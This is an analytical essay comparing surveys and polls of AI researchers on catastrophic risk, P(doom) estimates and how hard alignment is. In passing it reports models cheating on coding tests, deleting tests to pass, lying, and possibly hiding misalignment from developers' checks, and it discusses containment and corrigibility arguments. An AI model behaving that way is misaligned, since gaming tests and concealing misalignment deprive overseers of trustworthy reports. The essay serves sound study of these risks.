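| Buck Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | Maybe 20% |
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
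| Neel Nanda (DeepMind) | AI leads to human extinction | Not specified | At least 10% |

The second and third estimates appear in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), and Nanda's appears in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post). Three of the four people chose a figure near 10%, but those figures are comparable only if they cover the same period. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk every year adds up to about 65% over ten years.

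Estimates can also be closer than they look. In a comment on the summit results, Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, compared with Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. But Shlegeris mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction, which would put the chance of extinction through a takeover in that decade at about 9%, slightly below Hubinger's figure.

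Shlegeris's later estimate of 20% for a single year suggests that he had become more worried, though it also covers disasters short of takeover, such as major wars. In 2021, the reader who compared Bensinger's results with published estimates listed Shlegeris's as higher than the poll's and Christiano's as lower, although Christiano's covered only one kind of alignment failure.

Many of these forecasters were responding to the same METR report, so if it turns out to be wrong, many of the new forecasts will be wrong too. Lifland and his co-authors call the report the single biggest source of their change of mind, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many others revising their forecasts in response to it. He thinks they should have done so months earlier, when companies were already describing how fast they were moving.

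Safety researchers also disagree with one another. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and considers a loss of human control that year realistic but unlikely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. The two also disagree about how well future AI systems would treat people, and whether the fairly pleasant behaviour of current systems is much evidence of this.

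An expert panel that was not limited to safety researchers gave far lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the panel's estimates of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute published these numbers in September, before METR's report, but two months of news don't easily explain the gap. Christiano's figure for one year is about thirty times the panel's for the whole period to 2030.

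Public statements like these can't replace a new poll. Journalists and podcasters seek out people with striking views, and a researcher whose estimate has stayed at 5% has little reason to announce it. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term "P(doom)" has suddenly become mainstream. That gives worried researchers a larger audience, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

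### Whether the spread narrowed

The three polls produced five medians for the overall probability of disaster.

| Poll | Event | Cause | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including war and misuse | None | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including war and misuse | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021, first question | Future drastically less valuable | Too little technical safety research | None | 20% | About 30% |
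| May 2021, second question | Future drastically less valuable | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | None | 30% | About 40% |
| February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Comparing the last row of the table with the first row, or with Bensinger's second question, doesn't measure a change of opinion, because different people answered different questions. The median rises from 10% to 25% in under six years in the first comparison and falls from 30% to 25% in the second.

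The questions also can't be ranked by breadth. The summit's question had a deadline, unlike the first one from 2020, which should lower the answers. But it also covered every cause and included forms of disempowerment that some attendees did not think bad, which should raise them. Nobody knows which effect was larger. The 50-year question from 2020 has a time limit closer to the summit's, and its median of 5% makes the apparent rise steeper, but it covered only AI and respondents were offered the same list of mostly low probabilities.

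The medians of the first two polls, taken nine months apart, differed by 20 points. The likely causes include wording, answer format and MIRI's share of the respondents. The gap between 2020 and 2026 is only 15 points, so differences in method could account for all of it, even if researchers' opinions had not changed.

The middle half of the summit's answers spanned 36 points, and the standard deviation of all the answers was 24 points. The organisers of the 2020 poll reported the range of the middle half of answers for each scenario, but not for the overall risk.

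The 2020 mean of 23% and median of 10% limit what the standard deviation for the overall risk could have been. It must have been at least 13 points, because a mean can never lie more than one standard deviation from the median. It could have been as high as about 39 points, if most respondents had answered close to zero and a fifth had answered 100%. The summit's standard deviation of 24 points is well inside that range, so the spread could have widened, narrowed or stayed the same.

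Bensinger's survey included a pair of answers near 2% and a pair near 97%, while answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%. The summit's slightly narrower range could be due to the absence of one or two people with unusual views.

The polls therefore provide no evidence that safety researchers' estimates converged between 2020 and 2026. Disagreement was still wide in February 2026, even among people concerned enough about existential risk to attend the same small meeting. A quarter of them put the danger at 14% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. The later warnings may mean that the typical estimate has since risen, but if the most worried researchers raised theirs the most, the spread will have grown too.

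## Why experts differ about catastrophic risk, and how the question shapes the answer

Researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk differ widely, perhaps because they hold different underlying beliefs about what advanced AI will be like. Severin Field looked for those beliefs in a survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

### AI as a tool or an agent

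Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth of them replied. Most of the people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. The few safety researchers who took part came mostly from that fellowship. Every average score Field gives for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, which implies that only seven people answered.

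Respondents scored nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. AGI here meant AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The table shows shortened versions of seven of the statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
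|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
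| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field identified two outlooks from the correlations between answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

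Field does not say how many respondents held each outlook, and the respondents may not form two separate camps. Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which can mean they share as little as 6% of their variation. Michael and colleagues found stronger correlations among NLP researchers, whose opinions still did not divide into two camps.

The outlooks also explain less than they seem to, because each includes a judgement about the risk itself. The tool view, for example, includes the belief that the risk is overstated, so it is partly circular to say that people are unconcerned because they hold it. Beliefs about goals and off switches are better candidate explanations. Safety researchers differed from academics by less than 0.4 points on whether drives towards self-preservation will emerge, but by more than 1.6 points on whether people can always turn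 AI off. The two groups may disagree less about how advanced AI will behave than about whether anyone could stop it, though seven people are too few to establish this.

In the abstract, Field stresses that 78% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the detailed results give 77%). But 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone can want researchers to take a risk seriously and still think public debate exaggerates it. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. It may also be too high for experts as a whole because, as Field acknowledges, people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond.

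### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms, including instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. The share was higher, because the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and about 16% knew a little. The other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

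The least concerned respondents tended to know the fewest safety terms. Field concludes that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Of the people who knew the term well, 29% expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. But only 21% of the sample, about 20 people, knew the term well, so the difference amounts to two or three of them.

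The difference is larger between respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and those who didn't. Only 15% of those who knew it thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The seven safety researchers probably account for part of this gap. Their average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the 20 or so people who knew the term, about three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. That would reduce the gap from 26 points to 18, and one changed answer among those 13 would move it by about 8 points.

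Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea behind it. About half of the respondents expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, so at least about 14% must have accepted this while barely knowing the term. Respondents were also unfamiliar with some terms from their own field, as about 43% had either never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory, or had only heard of it.

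Even a strong correlation between familiarity with AI safety terms and concern about catastrophe would not show that ignorance causes low concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, while those who find the first few essays unconvincing may stop reading before they encounter more of the terms. Both familiarity and concern may also come from a researcher's social circle. A student who joins a safety fellowship hears terms like "instrumental convergence" every week and spends time with people who think catastrophe is likely. She could adopt their estimates without examining the arguments closely.

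A much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, does not settle the matter. It asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Of those who had thought about it a lot, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. Yet the paper also reports a median of 5% for both those who had thought more and those who had thought less. If the groups are the same, these results conflict, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% must have a median above 10%. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

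### A short experiment and a better one

One part of Field's survey did test cause and effect. Each respondent scored the statements, read a randomly assigned passage for up to five minutes, and then scored the statements again. One passage was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about powerful technologies. A third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. For comparison, some respondents read a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

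Respondents liked Russell's passage best, but none of the passages changed opinions much. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Some respondents left comments showing disagreement rather than ignorance. One said the passage they had read naively extended a trend on a graph, without allowing for the possibility that it might level off.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Scores for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so with groups this small, two final averages would have to differ by roughly 0.7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's scores before and after is more sensitive, but people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to appear consistent.

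Field suggests that people resisted the readings because their worldviews are robust. That is in tension with the idea that they are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. If both are true, a few minutes of reading must be far too little to make up for what they don't know.

A better experiment would recruit researchers who had not sought out the safety literature and randomly assign some to a course on it lasting several weeks, and others to an equally demanding course on another subject. It would measure everyone's beliefs before the course, just afterwards and a year later. Because the assignment would be random, earlier concern could not explain a difference between the groups.

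The organisers could separate the effect of the arguments from social influence by assigning worried researchers to lead some of the safety classes and well-read sceptics to lead the others, with the same reading list. If the students' concern mostly matched their teacher's, social influence would be the better explanation. A separate study could follow new doctoral students for several years to see whether worry or knowledge of the literature usually comes first.

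### Asking for a probability

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace and colleagues conducted for the research organisation AI Impacts, respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Journalists soon reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of someone who already feared catastrophe, and that some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part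 but regretted it because the questions specified no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the survey for leaving out conferences devoted to AI ethics. She also suspected that senior people with full inboxes were less likely to reply.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told the magazine that existential risk deserves at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of other concerns, and she gives a longer defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who answered any questions reached the end, so few could have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people preoccupied with AI risk can't be the reason for the headline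 figure.

Dietterich is right that one question told respondents to assume very advanced AI, but the three that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment did not, and their median answers were at least as high. Mitchell is right that senior researchers replied less often. Those with more than 1,000 citations were about 69% as likely to respond as others, but seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. Nonresponse remains a problem, since 85% of invited researchers did not reply. AI Impacts acknowledges that it could learn more by paying some people much more than the usual $50 and checking whether their answers differed.

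The organisers' tests show that wording matters. One version of the extinction question covered only catastrophes due to "human inability to control" AI, yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the version covering all advances in AI. The polls of safety researchers in 2020 and 2021 produced a similar puzzle, but in these tests the organisers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different views. The shares who answered 10% or more were much closer, at 51% and 47%, so the gap between the medians may be due in large part to people's preference for round numbers.

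Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, although occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that her respondents made the same kind of mistake, because someone who meant one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%.

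The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is. It is better evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, which is mainly how Grace uses it.

### Asking for a worry

O'Donovan and colleagues reject this approach altogether, objecting that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking them for probabilities conceals how diverse and uncertain their views are. Their team at University College London (UCL) wanted to learn what AI researchers value and worry about. In June and July 2024 it emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint archive, and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

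The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only the people whose answers the team used. Both figures are well below the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in its own survey, and UCL offered no payment.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. One researcher, with colleagues' advice, sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to at most three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the loss of jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk. The team concludes that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology and that public debate gives too much attention to extinction.

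The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Karanam describes the sorting in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and concedes that the figure "doesn’t tell the full story". The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer under "safety" was that AGI is approaching and we are not ready for it. Together with existential risk, these categories cover 12% of answers if none overlap, slightly more than malicious use, but only 4% if they overlap as much as possible. The broader categories for everyday harms would also grow if the team merged them, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

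Respondents' concerns also varied with their beliefs about AGI. Of the 51% who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%). This fits Field's finding that people who thought AGI too far away to worry about also tended to hold other sceptical beliefs.

### How the same people can seem worried and unworried

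Many people can be concerned about a harm even if few name it in answer to an open question. In the UCL survey, only 8.8% of respondents named misinformation as their greatest worry, but 77% ticked misinformation and fake news when they could choose any number of harms from a list, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. The 3.4% who named extinction are likewise clearly a minimum for the share concerned about it, though we can't assume that share would rise as much on a list.

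Suppose 100 researchers all believe AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. If a pollster asks for their greatest worry, all 100 might reasonably say misinformation, since it is already happening and they can do something about it. A newspaper could then report that none of the researchers named extinction as their greatest worry. If the pollster instead asks for the probability of extinction, the median answer is 5%, and the newspaper could report that AI researchers see a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction. Both reports would be accurate, but readers would think they described very different groups.

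The open question has room for only one harm, while researchers can give a high probability to any number of them. People also tend to name whatever comes to mind first, which in 2024 was more likely to be deepfakes than an AI takeover. A question about extinction makes everyone think about it, including people who never had, and pushes them to give a number. The phrase "worries you" also suggests the present, whereas a question about extinction with no deadline covers the whole future.

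The two surveys agree more than their headlines suggest. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents how much concern 11 possible harms deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh, ranked by the share calling for extreme concern. AI researchers in both surveys thus put misinformation ahead of catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, even though those in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction a probability that most people would find alarming.

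Researchers can also think a problem is important without prioritizing work on it now. In the AI Impacts survey, 54% thought the alignment problem, as Russell describes it, was very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

Neither team reports asking the same people for both their greatest worry and a probability of extinction. Researchers who did so would need to ask the open question about worries first, so that mentioning extinction could not influence the answers. They could then have respondents rate a list of harms and either give a probability of extinction or say that they have no basis for one. They could also show a random half of the respondents examples of rare events before asking for the probability, to measure how much the answers depend on how the question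 is asked.

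## How hard alignment researchers think the problem is

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are only indirect evidence of how hard researchers think alignment is. A safety researcher who says 30% may think alignment is very hard, or may mostly fear war and misuse. Three polls deal with alignment more directly. In 2022, eight DeepMind researchers rated a list of arguments for expecting failure. In 2024, about 125 alignment researchers judged whether their field was on track. In 2026, a panel of 14 researchers and the readers of a web forum judged whether a deceptive AI could hide from people trying to inspect it.

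### Two views of the difficulty

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 arguments for pessimism about alignment. He argues that developers are not on course to solve the difficulties in the time available, on the first critical try. The first try matters because if a system is capable of killing everyone, a failure may leave nobody to learn from it. He does not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat scientists who had 100 years and unlimited retries.

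Yudkowsky draws an analogy to the history of neural networks. For decades, researchers built networks with sigmoids, S-shaped functions that squeeze each unit's output into a narrow range, before they discovered and widely adopted the ReLU, a simpler function that works better. A textbook from the future might contain equally simple fixes for alignment. Without that textbook, he expects developers to face the critical moment with the equivalent of sigmoids.

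Jan Leike is much more hopeful. In 2023 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers had "a real angle of attack on the problem" that they could keep improving and that would probably work. One of his reasons was that judging work is often easier than producing it. If that holds for alignment research, AI systems can do part of the research while people check the results.

In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had been unsure whether models would stay aligned as reinforcement learning was scaled up, because in some threat models this kind of training produces agents that develop their own goals and learn to deceive. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning did behave worryingly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot.

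Some researchers are more optimistic than Leike. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that no new model will give its developer a decisive advantage, since models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly. He concludes that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He also thinks that models learn a good understanding of human values from their training text. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

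Many of the researchers who are pleased with current models still expect serious trouble later. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would. But he, Leike and Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that the hardest part will be overseeing systems much more capable than people. Leike said researchers are still working "on easy mode". Much of the dispute is therefore about whether methods that work on today's models will keep working on superhuman ones, and whether developers will notice in time if they don't.

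### Eight researchers on 43 arguments for ruin

In August 2022, two months after Yudkowsky published his list of AGI ruin arguments, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of it in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The alignment teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff. Each respondent marked every argument as "agree", "mostly agree", "unclear", "mostly disagree" or "disagree", and could add comments. Some rated Yudkowsky's original text and others rated a summary of one or two sentences, though all eight had read the original at some point. The published tables sort the answers to each argument from agreement to disagreement, so readers cannot tell which answers came from the same person.

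The team listed the arguments that drew the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most divided opinions. The table counts these arguments by section of Yudkowsky's list.

| Group of arguments | Total | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most divided | Not singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic challenges | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The leap from safe to dangerous conditions | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
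| Giving a system the intended goals | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Seeing what a system is thinking | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Other schemes that Yudkowsky thinks won't work | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Society's inadequate response | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 43 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 14 |

The nine arguments with the most agreement were, in shortened form:

- AGI will not stop at human ability, and will learn from less evidence than people need.
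- A sufficiently capable unaligned system could easily overpower humanity.
- A system that learns to solve the problems its developers care about will also be able to solve problems they would rather it didn't.
- Some problems may first appear only in situations that are already dangerous.
- Training a system on an objective does not make the system itself pursue that objective.
- Developers have no reliable way to calculate whether an output is aligned.
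- Reasoning about how to achieve goals works against corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.
- A powerful AI will consider options that people cannot foresee.
- Human operators have weaknesses that make a strong AI hard to contain.

Someone who accepts all nine arguments believes that developers could build a system capable of taking over, and that they might not know whether it wanted to. But the respondents attached conditions to many of the arguments. One thought the claim about overpowering humanity depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high". Another accepted that corrigibility conflicts with pure goal-seeking, but rejected Yudkowsky's apparent view that all capable systems tend towards it. Developers may avoid much of this conflict if they can build capable systems that are less single-minded.

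The respondents disagreed most with Yudkowsky's claim that somebody must use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a task large enough to prevent others from building an AI that destroys the world. They agreed that somebody had to end the dangerous period, but not through one sudden move by a small group. One suggested using AI to explain the risks, design better regulation and speed up alignment research. This respondent expected most of the world to be content with more limited systems that still created a lot of wealth, and to oppose the few people who wanted to build an extremely ambitious AGI.

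The other three most disputed arguments were about researchers and their plans. Yudkowsky wrote that the field confuses itself by switching between two targets, a corrigible AI and a "sovereign" one that acts on humanity's behalf without needing permission. He also wrote that he did not know how to train people to notice fatal problems without his help, and that a world likely to survive would already have a plan. One respondent replied that people in every field make progress without having thought of all the arguments themselves.

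### One disagreement that spreads

The 16 divisive arguments may contain far fewer than 16 separate disagreements. The four in the strategic group form one line of reasoning. Yudkowsky argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. Building only weak AI systems will not be enough, because somebody else will build a strong one, and preventing that takes a system powerful enough to be dangerous. He concludes that the people who save the world must run a system that could kill everyone and rely on its goals to keep it from doing so.

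A respondent who rejects the first step has little reason to accept the rest. Several commenters made this dependence explicit. One agreed that weak systems would be insufficient "assuming" that the world could not cooperate, and another accepted the need to run a dangerous system if weak ones were insufficient. On cooperation, three commenters answered "unclear" and one mostly disagreed. One of the undecided thought a worldwide agreement would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western AI laboratories was feasible and might provide enough time. The eight therefore disagreed partly about politics, a subject on which their knowledge of machine learning gives them no special authority.

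Yudkowsky's central claim, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, appears in none of the team's three lists. At least half of the respondents mostly agreed with it, but two called it misleading. Another noted that the claim is true by definition if a "dangerous" level of intelligence means one at which failure leads to extinction. A fourth thought that getting alignment right the first time might largely mean holding capabilities back until researchers had solved alignment. These respondents accepted the claim but did not share the hopelessness that Yudkowsky draws from it.

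Respondents were more openly divided about whether researchers can prepare for the problems of superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects many of these problems not to appear naturally in weaker, safe systems. Some respondents replied that researchers can produce examples on purpose, such as a system that tampers with its own reward. Researchers now do this regularly with "model organisms", models in which they try to cause a particular kind of misalignment so they can study it. Hubinger told Transformer that these give researchers "a testing ground for iteration". Researchers can use them to practise on known problems, but can't use them to rule out other problems in a superhuman system.

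### Later judgements of the same arguments

In a comment on *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* more than a year after the poll, Victoria Krakovna guessed that the team's answers would be about the same or show somewhat more disagreement with Yudkowsky, though she hadn't repeated the poll. She was somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation because governments and the public had begun to take the risks seriously. Language models also seemed to her "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability", meaning that they pursued goals less relentlessly than she might have expected.

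Krakovna also observed that AI systems were so far becoming useful for alignment work slightly faster than they were becoming good at deception and manipulation, though she warned that this could change. She had hoped other groups would run the same poll, and a few people asked for the template, but nobody seems to have used it, so no one can compare DeepMind's answers with those of Anthropic or MIRI.

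In April 2026, a LessWrong post, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, went through Yudkowsky's list again, and readers soon argued about individual entries. One was the claim that a highly intelligent system operates in conditions drastically different from those in which developers trained and tested a weaker one. The post accepted this claim but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. It argued that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to the next model, and so on.

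A critic replied that developers who proceed this way make an opponent more intelligent and then rely on it to do nothing drastic while they update their defences. He compared this to building a wall to keep out a clever thief, who learns to climb it. Another critic argued that Anthropic's methods for checking its models work largely because the models cannot yet cover up misalignment, and that the evidence from these methods was becoming less reliable.

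Small steps help if each model is too weak to exploit the gaps in the previous model's safeguards. They help less if a model can conceal a problem until it is much stronger, because developers would think each step had succeeded. More successful steps can't easily show which case is true, since optimists and pessimists both expect success until a model can hide failure.

Readers also disagreed about Yudkowsky's claim that no known method makes an AI care about things in the world instead of the signals it receives. A coding model, for example, might aim for working software or only for a report that the tests passed. One reader thought the claim was false and pointed out that earlier models deleted tests to get a pass more often than later ones. Another accepted that a model might care about the world, but said developers have no reliable way to choose what it cares about. The first reader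 found this reasonable, so they agreed on the practical problem while still disagreeing about Yudkowsky's argument.

### Whether research is on track

Berg and colleagues polled many more people in 2024. Their company, AE Studio, does alignment research. In its recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers*, the company offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each completed form, which took 10 to 15 minutes. Most respondents were under 30. About 40% had been in the field for at least two years, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

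The donations may have affected who answered the survey. One respondent, Williams, heard about it in the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a programme that needed money at the time, and filled it in largely for the $40 donation. Williams was not sure they qualified as an alignment researcher. Respondents directed $1,480 of the $3,720 in donations (about 40%) to the camp, although only seven of 124 said they were involved with it.

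Respondents generally did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived, with "somewhat disagree" the most common answer. They also thought that current projects left many plausible approaches unexplored. About two-thirds supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Williams examined the published answers and found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with 75% of the rest. AE Studio's *Alignment Survey Dashboard* contains the anonymised answers and the software for analysing them.

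More recent sources also show doubt about progress. In memos written for the February 2026 summit, attendees broadly agreed that current safety frameworks and evaluations are necessary but insufficient. In CaML's July 2026 poll, only three of 73 voters thought that research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) was on track, and its panel also leaned towards disagreeing. However, s-risk research is a small field, and some respondents said they could hardly tell what progress would look like.

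These groups all believe that present efforts fall short, but people can believe this and still disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky thinks the field is not on course because the problem is too hard to solve without retries. Someone who finds the problem quite manageable could also answer "somewhat disagree", because too few people work on it or because companies are moving too fast. Greenblatt, for example, told Transformer that the risk depends heavily "on how much people try". He has written that political will, international coordination and large investments in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. Stuart Russell likewise thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it unless governments regulate them.

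Respondents in 2024 were also more optimistic than they had predicted about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. They may still have doubted that this progress would solve the problem.

A similar ambiguity affected the polls that Jasmine Brazilek and colleagues published in June 2026. In one poll, respondents voted on whether robust alignment requires developers to intervene during pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Michael Dickens, who later sat on CaML's panel, called this the wrong question because he did not expect any current approach to work. Brazilek explained that people could vote "disagree" either because they thought later training was sufficient or because they thought researchers needed an entirely new approach.

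Researchers also set different standards for success. Dawn Drescher, another future panellist, wrote in the same discussion that people interested in decision theory usually mean something very sophisticated by alignment. Others only mean that an AI tries to act roughly as a well-intentioned person would. She considered the sophisticated goal good but very hard, and the modest one dangerous. Hubinger's opinion of Claude 3 Opus suggests that developers have already come close to the modest goal.

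### Which research looks promising

AE Studio also asked respondents to rate different kinds of alignment research. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Practical work on existing models, such as removing deceptive behaviour or making goals more robust, ranked next. Plans to have AI solve alignment ranked lower, and theoretical work, including corrigibility and systems that developers could mathematically prove safe, ranked lowest.

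Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because these fields offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. They also suspect that the popularity of these fields may be a local optimum, better than nearby alternatives but not the best strategy overall. The survey didn't include a question about motives, so it can't confirm this explanation. AE Studio also has an interest in the answer. It pursues neglected approaches, most of which would probably fall into the unpopular theoretical category, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge.

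The ranking is nonetheless hard to reconcile with strong confidence in the field. Respondents preferred the most popular research but still thought the whole portfolio inadequate. Evaluations may partly explain this, because a test can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to fix it. Some DeepMind respondents made a similar point about interpretability in 2022, when four mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that discovering a model's plan to kill people would not enable anyone to build a stronger model without such a plan. But one of them added that the discovery would transform the debate among researchers, companies and governments, and two hoped to use interpretability during training to avoid producing such a model.

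### What respondents thought their colleagues believed

Respondents predicted their colleagues' ranking of research areas very accurately but did much worse on some other questions. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the alignment community in general did. They also predicted that colleagues would see work on AI safety and capabilities as incompatible, a view most respondents rejected.

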